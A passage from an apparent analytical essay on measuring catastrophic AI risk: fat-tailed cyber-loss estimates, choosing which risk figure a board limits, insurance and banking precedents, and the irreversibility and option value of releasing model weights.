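The number of records breached is a poor proxy for dollar losses, because a breach of 100 million records may not cost 100 times as much as a breach of one million. If cost rose with the square root of the number of records, a tail exponent of 0.43 for records would become 0.86 for dollars, which means a thinner tail. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) found thinner tails for financial losses than for records. They used two commercial databases, Advisen and SAS, and separated malicious events from negligent ones.

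| Dollar losses | Events used to fit the tail | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

Three of the four intervals include 1, so these data cannot show whether the average is finite. The estimates also depend on the formula and on where the tail starts. For malicious events in SAS, those of Eling and colleagues range from 0.70 to 0.97. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, also used Advisen data and found exponents mostly below 0.5. Of the more than 132,000 events in the database, only 3,792 had both a dollar loss and the company details they needed.

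By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) concludes that the average loss is finite. It analyses complaints that individuals and companies made to the French Gendarmerie. Its database holds more than 200,000 records, far more than the others. But the Gendarmerie polices rural and suburban France, not the big cities, so the database may contain few of the multinational losses that make a tail fat.

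The newest estimate concerns events that hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. Four were known catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, and the rest were smaller. Insurers' payouts don't measure the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims. They found a Pareto exponent of 0.74 in the notation used here. A log-normal curve fitted slightly better, but not by enough to rule out the Pareto.

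From this they estimate that an event costing $200 billion should occur about once in 206 years, which they find reassuring because natural disasters of that size have struck twice in the past 20 years. But the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years. Their figures also have the typical pattern of a fat tail, with the rarest event contributing most to the average annual loss. A $2 billion event every 4.2 years costs an average of about $0.5 billion a year, a $200 billion event every 206 years costs $1 billion, and a $2 trillion event every 906 years costs $2.2 billion.

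Henderson and colleagues also suggest that the tail might end sooner than a Pareto distribution's because large events may provoke reactions that limit them. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before the malware reached them.

The combined evidence suggests an exponent near 1 for dollar losses, with plausible values from about 0.5 to 1.2. These exponents do not transfer to an attack that kills 10,000 people, because none of the studies counted deaths and such an attack would work differently from a theft of records. However, the exponents do show that fat tails are already a problem for the ordinary cyber losses FAIR was designed to measure.

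### How common FAIR inputs leave out the tail

The documentation for pyfair, a free program for FAIR analysis, says users will most often see BetaPERT inputs. A BetaPERT distribution is a smooth, single-peaked curve set by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. An online cyber-risk textbook from Boise State University teaches both this distribution and the triangular distribution, which uses the same three values. Both distributions assign zero probability to any loss above the expert's maximum.

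The 90% range for the developer's outage losses ran from $150 million to $600 million. If the analyst treats $600 million as a maximum, a loss above $2 billion is impossible. Under the log-normal curve used earlier, such a loss happens about once in three million years. If losses above $600 million instead follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.74, it happens about once in 490 years. All three assumptions fit the same expert estimate, because a 90% range doesn't specify how far outside it the other 10% of losses might lie.

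The outage stays within the board's 1% limit in every version, since it costs more than $600 million in only 0.5% of years. But with the Pareto tail and a cap at the developer's equity, the average outage costs about $570 million instead of $330 million. The second data centre then saves about $28 million a year and becomes worth buying at $25 million. An outage may well have a thin tail, since there is a limit to how much a company can refund its customers, but the analyst has to argue for that rather than assume it by using a three-value input.

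The tail of a log-normal curve can be thick enough to represent rare, extreme losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, a 2022 study, fitted a log-normal curve to losses whose mean was about 160 times their median. To reproduce that ratio, an analyst would need a 90% range whose top was about 36,000 times its bottom. Few experts would be willing to give a range that wide, and the top of the range for the outage is only four times the bottom.

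FAIR itself does not require bounded inputs, because the Open Group has the analyst choose the shape of the distribution. But its standard counts an estimate as accurate if the actual loss falls within the stated range. An analyst could pass that test nine times in ten and still miss a loss larger than all the others combined.

Using a single average creates a similar problem. In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues used a mean ransom payment of $1.6 million. The sources they consulted gave averages from about $550,000 to $1 million for 2025. Differences between the surveys explain some of this spread, but averages of fat-tailed losses would differ even if every survey had used the same method.

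### Weitzman's dismal theorem

FAIR counts every dollar equally, so its average becomes infinite only if the losses have a very fat tail and no cap. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that the problem is more serious when an analysis accounts for how much worse it is to lose a dollar when little is left. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future.

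He begins with uncertainty about the tail. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, y, follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but people must estimate the distribution's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit those observations produces a Student's t-distribution, whose tails fall only as a power of y. More data make the tails thinner, but never as thin as those of the normal distribution.

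Weitzman then converts consumption into well-being with a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

The value of one more certain unit in the future is then the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures:

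E[C^(−η)] = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. As y falls towards disaster, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, but the probability shrinks only as a power. The product grows without limit, and the average is infinite. Taken literally, people should give up any amount of present consumption for a little more security. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

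Because nobody can act on an infinite figure, he assumes that consumption cannot fall below a floor. He ties this floor to a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The figure is then finite, but it rises without limit as the floor approaches zero.

A simplified case shows how much depends on the floor. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption stays at today's level and a 1% chance that it falls to some fraction of that level, with every fraction equally likely. If η is 2 and consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, a certain dollar in the future is worth about $3 now. With a floor of 0.1%, it is worth $21, and with a floor of 0.01%, $201. An analyst could not determine the right floor from any historical record.

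### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first economic models of climate change, credits Weitzman with an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions (*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, 2009). The tail of the distribution must be fat enough, and the harm from losing consumption must grow without limit as consumption nears zero. People who valued consumption this way would give up almost everything to remove any chance of zero consumption, however small, and nobody behaves that way.

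Nordhaus also concludes that the right level of spending depends partly on society's ability to use new knowledge to prevent the event, according to *Once In A Centillion Years*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of his later article on the subject. If people can learn that a disaster is coming and act in time, they can prevent some of the most extreme losses. This argument works well for climate change, which takes decades, but is much weaker for an attack that is over in days.

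In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck agrees that a fat tail combined with the standard utility function implies giving up close to 100% of GDP to reduce emissions. But he argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to be unlimited, and that once it has an upper limit, this no longer follows, even if the tail is fat.

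Pindyck adds that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In the simplified case, if consumption were certain to halve, there would be no tail, but a dollar in that future would be worth $4, compared with $3 under the 1% risk of collapse with a floor of 1%. An analyst who looks only at the tail could therefore neglect a moderate loss that is very likely.

The infinite result depends on both a fat tail and an unlimited value for the last dollar, and Pindyck's objection to the second assumption is convincing. But his upper limit plays the same role as Weitzman's floor, and somebody still has to choose it. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. The main idea is that average losses depend on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast damages rise. Neither reply undermines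 that idea, and it also applies to the average losses calculated for the example developer.

### Estimating a tail from few events

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for record floods, offers a way to estimate a tail without modelling ordinary losses. The analyst picks a high threshold u and studies only the losses above it. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

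P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + y/μ)^(−α)

where μ sets the scale. A higher threshold makes the approximation better but leaves fewer events to fit.

The Hill estimator is the simplest way to estimate α. The analyst divides each loss by the threshold, takes logarithms, averages them, and inverts the result. Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10 million: $12 million, $18 million, $25 million, $60 million and $300 million. The logarithms average 1.38, so α is 0.73 and the theoretical average loss is infinite. Because there are so few losses, removing only the $300 million event would raise α to 1.15 and make the theoretical average finite.

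The margin of error for the exponent α shrinks slowly, roughly as α divided by the square root of the number of events. Telling an exponent of 0.9 from 1 with 95% confidence takes about 300 extreme events. Eling and colleagues had between 34 and 87 for dollar losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. An analyst without data can borrow an exponent from a similar hazard, but must then justify the comparison.

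Estimating the maximum from data is riskier still. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for a maximum breach size and found strong statistical evidence of one, at about 200 million records. They expected this maximum to grow by half over the next five years. In 2017, news reports put a breach at Yahoo at nearly 3 billion accounts, 15 times their estimate. The breach dated from 2013, so it had already happened when they collected their data, but nobody had disclosed it.

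Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a method for cases where the maximum is known from other evidence. Their examples include war casualties, which cannot exceed the world's population. If L is the smallest loss and H the largest possible, they replace each loss y with

L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

This transformation barely changes losses far below the maximum, but it moves a loss at 99% of the maximum to about 4.6 times the maximum. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a fat tail to them with extreme-value theory, reverse the transformation, and obtain a finite average. Unlike a simple cap, which sets every larger loss equal to the cap, this method makes the tail taper smoothly towards the maximum.

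For the $10 million Pareto example at α = 0.6, the method gives an average loss of about $870 million if H is $100 billion, and about $200 billion if H is $80 quadrillion. These averages are a little lower than with a simple cap, but they depend just as much on the maximum. The method is therefore more useful for deaths than for dollars, because the maximum number of living people an event can kill, about 8 billion, is known without pricing a life.

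### Testing the limit with several exponents

If the data can't settle the exponent, the developer can still check whether its decision depends on it. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) examines the same uncertainty in insurance pricing, where premiums depend on how insurers estimate the tail. Suppose, separately from the three scenarios, that the developer had exactly one incident a year costing at least $10 million.

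| Exponent | Yearly chance of losing over $2 billion | Average loss to the developer | Average loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1.2 | 0.17% | $51 million | $59 million |
| 1 | 0.5% | $95 million | $240 million |
| 0.74 | 2.0% | $320 million | $14 billion |
| 0.6 | 4.2% | $740 million | $230 billion |

The developer meets its 1% limit only if the exponent is above about 0.87. The interval that Eling and colleagues give for malicious events in Advisen, 0.63 to 1.17, extends both above and below that value. A board shown only the result for an exponent of 1 would see a risk of half the limit, although the evidence is also consistent with a risk of nearly four times the limit.

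The chance of losing more than $2 billion has one advantage over the average loss. It stays the same whether the largest possible loss is $50 billion or $80 quadrillion, so the board can use it without deciding what extinction would cost. But for the same reason, a board that looks only at that chance cannot distinguish a company that might lose $3 billion from one that might kill everybody.

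## Choosing the figure that the limit applies to

The example developer's board limits the chance of losing more than $2 billion in a year. It could instead limit the average annual loss, the 1-in-100-year loss or the expected shortfall. An analyst can calculate all four from the same loss exceedance curve, but the same company can be within a limit on one figure and over a limit on another.

### Four figures from one curve

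The average annual loss is the whole area under the curve. It suits budgeting, but it doesn't show how the losses are spread. An average of $80 million could mean losing $80 million every year or a 1-in-625 chance each year of losing $50 billion. If the tail is fat enough, the average can be infinite.

The 1-in-100-year loss, which financiers call value at risk at the 99% level, is the smallest sum that the company has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding in a year. The analyst finds it by reading across from 1% on the vertical axis. The name "1-in-100-year" is misleading, because a company with exactly a 1% yearly chance of a larger loss has a 63% chance of suffering at least one in a century. The figure also does not measure how large that loss would be.

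Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss within the worst 1% of years. If V is the 1-in-100-year loss, then

expected shortfall = V + (area under the curve to the right of V) ÷ 1%

This includes the size of extreme losses, so it depends on the part of the curve that analysts know least about.

The chance of exceeding a fixed sum comes from the same curve as value at risk, but is read up from $2 billion on the horizontal axis instead of across from a probability. As limits, the two are equivalent, because the chance of losing more than $2 billion is at most 1% exactly when the 1-in-100-year loss is at most $2 billion. But a board that sees only the dollar figure can't tell how close the company is to its limit.

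| Figure | The developer's losses | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $80.5 million | $800 billion |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $5.3 billion | $80 trillion |
| Chance of a loss over $2 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The combined annual chance of the attack or extinction is 0.101%, about a tenth of the developer's 1% limit. If the attack became eight times as likely, the combined chance would rise to about 0.8%, still within the limit. The 1-in-100-year loss would stay at $300 million, the cost of the outage alone, but expected shortfall would rise from $5.3 billion to $40 billion, four-fifths of the developer's equity.

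The choice of figure also determines whether the limit gives the board a reason to buy the $40 million safeguard, which halves the chance of the attack. The developer meets its existing limit without the safeguard. If the board applied the same $2 billion limit to expected shortfall, the developer would be far over it. The safeguard would reduce expected shortfall to $2.8 billion, so the developer would still need further precautions to comply.

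Expected shortfall is therefore the best of the four for the developer's own losses. It works badly for everyone's losses, where more than 99.9% of the $80 trillion comes from the guessed chance of extinction. If an expert lowered that guess from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the total would fall to $8 trillion. If the attack became ten times more likely, the total would rise by less than 0.2%, and a board watching only the total would not notice.

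Setting a separate limit for each scenario would prevent one scenario from hiding another. Kovrr, which sells cyber risk models, recommends using these limits alongside a limit on the total in *Cyber Risk Appetite Statements That Can Be Breached* (2026). It also advises using more than one kind of figure, since a modest average loss can hide an unacceptable risk of extreme losses.

### What insurance and bank regulators chose

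Financial regulators have used value at risk for decades, at levels stricter than 99%. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires an insurer to hold capital equal to its value at risk at the 99.5% level over one year. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains that this requirement is meant to let insurers pay claims through all events except those rarer than once in 200 years.

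Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, calls the 1-in-200-year level a fallacy. Two hundred years ago, Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars, and there were no cars. Records from then can't show how large a 1-in-200-year loss would be today, so the insurer has to extrapolate from a much shorter history.

The law also limits what goes into the calculation. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, covers "all quantifiable risks" and assumes the insurer will stay in business. An AI developer that copied this wording could leave out any catastrophe whose probability it considered unknowable. Even if it included the attack and extinction, its 99.5% value at risk would be $300 million.

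Basel II, the 2004 international agreement among bank regulators, let large banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems, and from outside events. According to *Theoretical Sensitivity Analysis for Quantitative Operational Risk Management* (2011), the models had to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year. Balta and de Fontnouvelle explain in *Basel II Operational Risk* that the aim is for a bank to hold enough capital that its assets will still exceed its liabilities a year later with a probability of 0.999.

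These models are the closest banking precedent for FAIR, since many of them also combined the frequency of losses with their size. Banks had far more data than AI developers have, and it was still too little. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) calls it "impossible in practice" to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses from observed losses alone. For a log-normal distribution like the one in its example, an analyst would need roughly 140,000 observations to estimate that percentile to within 10%, and a bank gets only one observation, its total loss, each year. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) says that five freak events in a sample of 5,000 losses are enough to make such an estimate meaningless.

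In 2016 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators behind the agreement, proposed to remove the models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that the models were too complex, and that banks modelled in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. This had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) also cite evidence that banks choose and calibrate risk models to make their reported risk look better.

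The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's accounts and past losses. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) criticises it as unstable and insensitive to risk. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to reuse their old models for the part of their capital that supervisors review case by case. A formula based on past losses would not help with an attack that has no precedent.

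The example shows how sensitive a 99.9% figure can be to small changes in estimated probabilities. The chance of the attack or extinction is 0.101%, just above the 0.1% cut-off, so the developer's value at risk at that level is $50 billion. If the experts estimated the chance of the attack at 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the figure would drop to $300 million.

Both standards are meant to keep financial firms solvent, but they allow for occasional failures. That is reasonable for one insurer, because others can take on its customers. A developer's board that applied the 99.5% level to the deaths of people outside the company would be using a standard that regulators chose for a different kind of harm.

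### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test avoids having to pick a percentile. SAMA's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2011), a rule from Saudi Arabia's central bank, has banks start with an outcome that would make their business unviable and work backwards to the events that could cause it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also requires firms to test their business plans to failure. An ordinary stress test starts with a bad event and measures the damage, so a company can pass by choosing an event it knows it would survive.

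A company can fail well before its money runs out. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the example of one whose trading partners lose confidence and stop dealing with it. An AI developer might similarly lose its customers or its permission to operate long before it had paid out $50 billion.

For the example developer, a reverse stress test could begin with a breach of the 1% limit. Suppose somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass the model's safeguards. In the scenario tree, this raises a group's chance of getting useful help from 20% to 80%, and the news increases attempts from 1 to 2.5 a year. The yearly chance of the attack is then 1%, and adding the chance of extinction puts the developer over its limit. The board can ask how quickly staff would notice such a change and what they would do, without first deciding how likely the change is.

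The result depends on which failure the board begins with. An exercise that begins with bankruptcy stops at $50 billion, so a board that cares about the number of deaths has to begin with harm to the public. The board also has to imagine how that harm could happen, and the exercise will turn up few ways if the people leading it don't want to find any.

Supervisors were slow to adopt reverse stress testing. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions’ stress testing* (2018) reported that only a few national supervisors required it, often just for recovery planning. According to the consultancy Zanders, the European Central Bank has since made a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk its theme for 2026.

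### Limits set in time

British regulators also created a limit that requires no sum of money or probability. Under rules in force since March 2022, banks and insurers must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, such as payments. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines it as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured by a length of time and any other relevant quantity. If a firm judges that five days without a service would endanger the country's financial stability, it must set its tolerance at no more than five days. The firm's board must approve the figure.

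The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021) explains that the regulators insisted on a time limit because they wanted firms to plan for keeping services running. Some firms objected that a compulsory time limit would become a box-ticking exercise. The regulators kept it but let firms add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions.

When a firm sets its impact tolerance, it must assume that the disruption will happen, and the PRA tells it to disregard the cause, probability and frequency. To comply, the firm has to show that it could recover in time, however improbable the disruption is. This is almost the reverse of the example developer's limit, which allows a loss of any size if it is unlikely enough.

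The limit also depends on harm to people outside the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers, sets its version at the point where further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to clients. One service can therefore have two tolerances. In a PRA example, a firm that holds securities for asset managers finds that a disruption would harm its clients after six hours but threaten its own soundness only after eight. The firm works to the six-hour limit, which satisfies both regulators.

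The same approach would suit the developer's outage. The $300 million cost is far below $2 billion, but a hospital or bank that relied on the model might be in serious trouble within a day. With a 12-hour tolerance, the developer would have to test whether its backup systems could meet that need. A limit can also combine time and money. *Re-engineering Enterprise Risk Appetite for Integrated Capacity Consumption* (Yee-Sobraques, 2025) suggests accepting up to $50 million in losses from a compromised supplier, provided that critical operations resume within ten business days. A $45 million breach that took six months to fix would break that limit.

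For the attack, the developer could limit how long a dangerous model stays available after staff learn of its misuse. That would be useful, but it would not limit the number of deaths, which no recovery plan can reverse. The rules also excuse firms from staying within their tolerances in circumstances "beyond severe or implausible", and many managers would describe the attack that way. The PRA partly makes up for this by telling firms to test scenarios in which they expect to fail. Directors must then judge whether each failure is acceptable and be ready to explain why.

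Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 resilience test will include a disruption scenario involving the most capable AI models. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected those models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

### Signs that a limit misses catastrophe

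A board can find most of the weaknesses of a dollar limit by changing one input at a time and watching the reported figure.

| Warning sign | Test | Result for the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse outcomes don't change the figure | Multiply the attack's deaths by 100 | None of the four figures for the developer's own losses changes |
| Catastrophes don't affect the figure at all | Remove the attack and extinction | The 1-in-100-year loss stays at $300 million |
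| The limit tolerates a much likelier catastrophe | Make extinction 100 times likelier | The chance of losing over $2 billion rises to 0.2%, still within the limit |
| The verdict depends on the percentile | Move from 99% to 99.9% | Value at risk jumps from $300 million to $50 billion |
| One guess determines the total | Make extinction ten times less likely | Expected shortfall for everyone falls from $80 trillion to $8 trillion |

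The third test is the most damaging. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the developer would stay within its limit until the chance of extinction reached about 0.9% a year. At that rate, humanity would have almost a 60% chance of dying out within a century.

Past results can also show that a limit is too loose. Kovrr suggests comparing a proposed limit with the company's last several risk assessments. If none of them would have crossed it in two years, the limit is probably too far from anything the company expects. The developer's limit would fail this check, since its estimate is a tenth of what the board allows. If the board tightened the limit to 0.2%, the developer would reach it if the attack became twice as likely. But estimates of the attack's likelihood differ a hundredfold, so the developer could cross the new limit, or return within it, just by consulting a different expert.

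Kovrr therefore advises recording the model version beside each result, so that directors can tell a change in method from a change in risk. The board can also have someone outside the risk team run last year's inputs through this year's model. If revisions keep lowering the figure whenever it nears the limit, the developer may be doing what the banks did.

Directors should also check the combined risk from activities that separate teams have approved. If ten subsidiaries each faced an independent 0.101% chance of a $50 billion loss, each would easily pass the 1% test, but the group would fail it because the chance of at least one such loss would be 1.005%. Risks also add up across the industry, where no board is responsible for the total. If ten developers each used their full 1% allowance on independent risks, the chance that at least one of them would lose more than $2 billion in a given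 year would be almost 10%.

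## Harm that cannot be undone

The example developer's board allows a 1% chance of losing more than $2 billion in any year, and this allowance resets in full every January. A company that lost $1.9 billion last year may run the same risk this year because its customers keep paying and its profits rebuild the equity. A yearly budget therefore assumes that the company can recover from its losses. Extinction would leave no next year to budget for. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the copies stay in circulation and their risk carries over into the next year.

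### How small yearly risks accumulate

If a disaster has the same probability p every year, and one year's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the board's limit) | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the attack) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
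| 1 in 100,000 (extinction) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the debate over the Brookhaven collider, whose supposed danger Posner priced, one group of physicists calculated that a ten-year run had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. They added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the second claim does not follow from the first. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each run carried a 1 in 50 million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. The group's figure was an upper bound, so the true risk may have been far smaller, but the bound alone could not show that running the collider for that long was safe.

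The formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If the risk of extinction started at 1 in 100,000 and fell by 10% each year, the total over all future time would be only about 1 in 10,000. A developer could therefore set a fixed lifetime allowance for this risk. An allowance of 1 in 10,000 would run out after ten years if the yearly risk stayed at 1 in 100,000, but would last indefinitely if the developer cut the risk by 10% every year.

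### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, cut off the dangerous ones, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a model carries the example's 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the attack. If the developer hosts the model and finds it dangerous, it can end the risk by switching the model off. If it has published the weights and they stay useful to attackers for ten years, the release creates about a 1% chance of the attack and an expected harm of $1.4 billion. A yearly account would show only $140 million of that in the year of release. The rest would appear in later years, when the developer could no longer do anything about it, so the analyst should charge the whole sum to the year of the decision. The ten-year figure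 is a guess, because defenders may fix the weaknesses that the model exploits, or attackers may find better ways to use it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, deals with persistence by adding a separate term to a model of open-weight release:

welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harms − one-time cost of irreversibility

The last term covers only losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies, while losses from ordinary misuse stay in the second term. Hosted models can have a one-time cost too, for example if thieves break into the provider. The last term makes irreversibility explicit, but the analyst has to supply its size.

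### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can approve irreversible projects too early. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it. A preserved forest can still be logged later, but logging it is permanent. If people will soon know more about what the forest is worth, leaving it standing until then has some value. Economists call this quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open while information arrives.

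Releasing a model can pose the same problem. Suppose a release brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model is harmful and causes $150 billion of irreversible harm in the second period. Waiting one period gives up the first $10 billion but reveals whether the model is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
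| Release now | $20 billion | −$130 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait, learn, then decide | $10 billion | $0 | $9 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A test that compares releasing now with never releasing would approve the release, because releasing now is worth $5 billion and never releasing is worth nothing. But waiting is worth $4 billion more than releasing now.

Economists disagree about which number to call the quasi-option value. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains that in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's sense, it is the value of the information to a developer that has decided to wait. Without the information, a release in the second period would have an expected value of 10 − 15 = −$5 billion, so the developer would not release and would get nothing. The information raises the value of waiting from zero to $9 billion, so the quasi-option value is $9 billion. The finance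 literature, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, measures the gain over the best now-or-never choice, which is 9 − 5 = $4 billion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the older term, quasi-option value, for this second figure. Both figures lead to the same decision, but a risk officer should say which one a report uses.

Releasing now is sometimes better than waiting. With a 5% chance of harm, releasing now would be worth $12.5 billion and waiting $9.5 billion. The two are equal at about 7.1%, but the now-or-never test would approve a release at anything below 13.3%. Between those two figures, a developer that ignores the chance to learn would therefore release when waiting is worth more. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that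 it should not be undertaken".

A reversible release would be better still. A developer that could host the model now, and withdraw it before the second period if it proved harmful, would gain $10 billion in the first period and an average of $9 billion in the second. Even if hosting brought only half the benefits of publishing the weights, it would be worth $9.5 billion, more than waiting.

Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD describes one, on tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

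### When waiting does not help

If the developer learns nothing while waiting, it faces the same gamble afterward but has lost one period of benefits. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that postponement gains nothing in this case. In the example, waiting would then be worth zero, while releasing now would be worth $5 billion. Partial knowledge may be enough to justify waiting. If the developer spends the period on tests that never flag a harmless model as harmful, waiting is better than releasing now as long as the tests catch more than about 71% of harmful models.

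Some facts may emerge only through use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company must drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily for developing the whole field at once. A hosted trial of an AI model with a few hundred users is like an exploratory well, because it can reveal such facts without the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

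In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately learns. But the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

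*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that pausing early is not always better than pausing late. Knowledge from today's models may lose value as models change, and stronger models may make safety research more productive. But a company that puts off learning faces risks without protection in the meantime.

Rivals can destroy the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that an option requires a credible right to wait and a meaningful choice later. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the first period, the 10% chance of harm arrives anyway, and the developer that waited has given up $10 billion without avoiding the risk. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 9 − 14q billion dollars, which falls below $5 billion once q exceeds about 29%.

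That calculation favours release because it assumes that a second dangerous model adds no harm and that the rival takes none of the developer's benefits. It also treats all attackers alike. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. In his illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and a typical defender has a 50% chance, so withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so withholding it would delay them. The expectation that a rival will release can also be self-fulfilling, since two developers who each expect the other to release will both release, even if both would rather wait.

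### Precaution can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people use the word "irreversible" too loosely. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction, so a person who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend those hours working instead. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) describes two more useful meanings. Economists call an act irreversible when it gives up flexibility that would have been valuable later. The second meaning applies to the loss of something unique, such as a species, which differs in kind from a loss of money. Permanence alone is not enough for either meaning, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and hardly anyone takes precautions against it.

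He objects to a simple rule against irreversible harm because precautions can cause irreversible harm too. He writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead a country to build more nuclear plants, which have lasting dangers of their own, and the country can't get back the money it spends on the change.

Delaying an AI model can also cause irreversible harm. If the $10 billion that the developer gives up by waiting consisted of medical advances, it would represent 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, and those deaths would be as final as any in the attack. A rule that considers only the danger of release fails because it ignores these deaths, but the quasi-option calculation already subtracts the $10 billion from the value of waiting.

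Sunstein adds that flexibility can be a weakness. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would change his mind when he heard the Sirens, and regulators may likewise want to bind themselves against lobbying or short-sightedness. He also discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, who observed that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it, so an environmental review has to come early to make any difference. Similarly, a developer that first tests a model after spending billions on training and announcing a launch date is less likely to wait, even though it still can.

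### The argument from ruin

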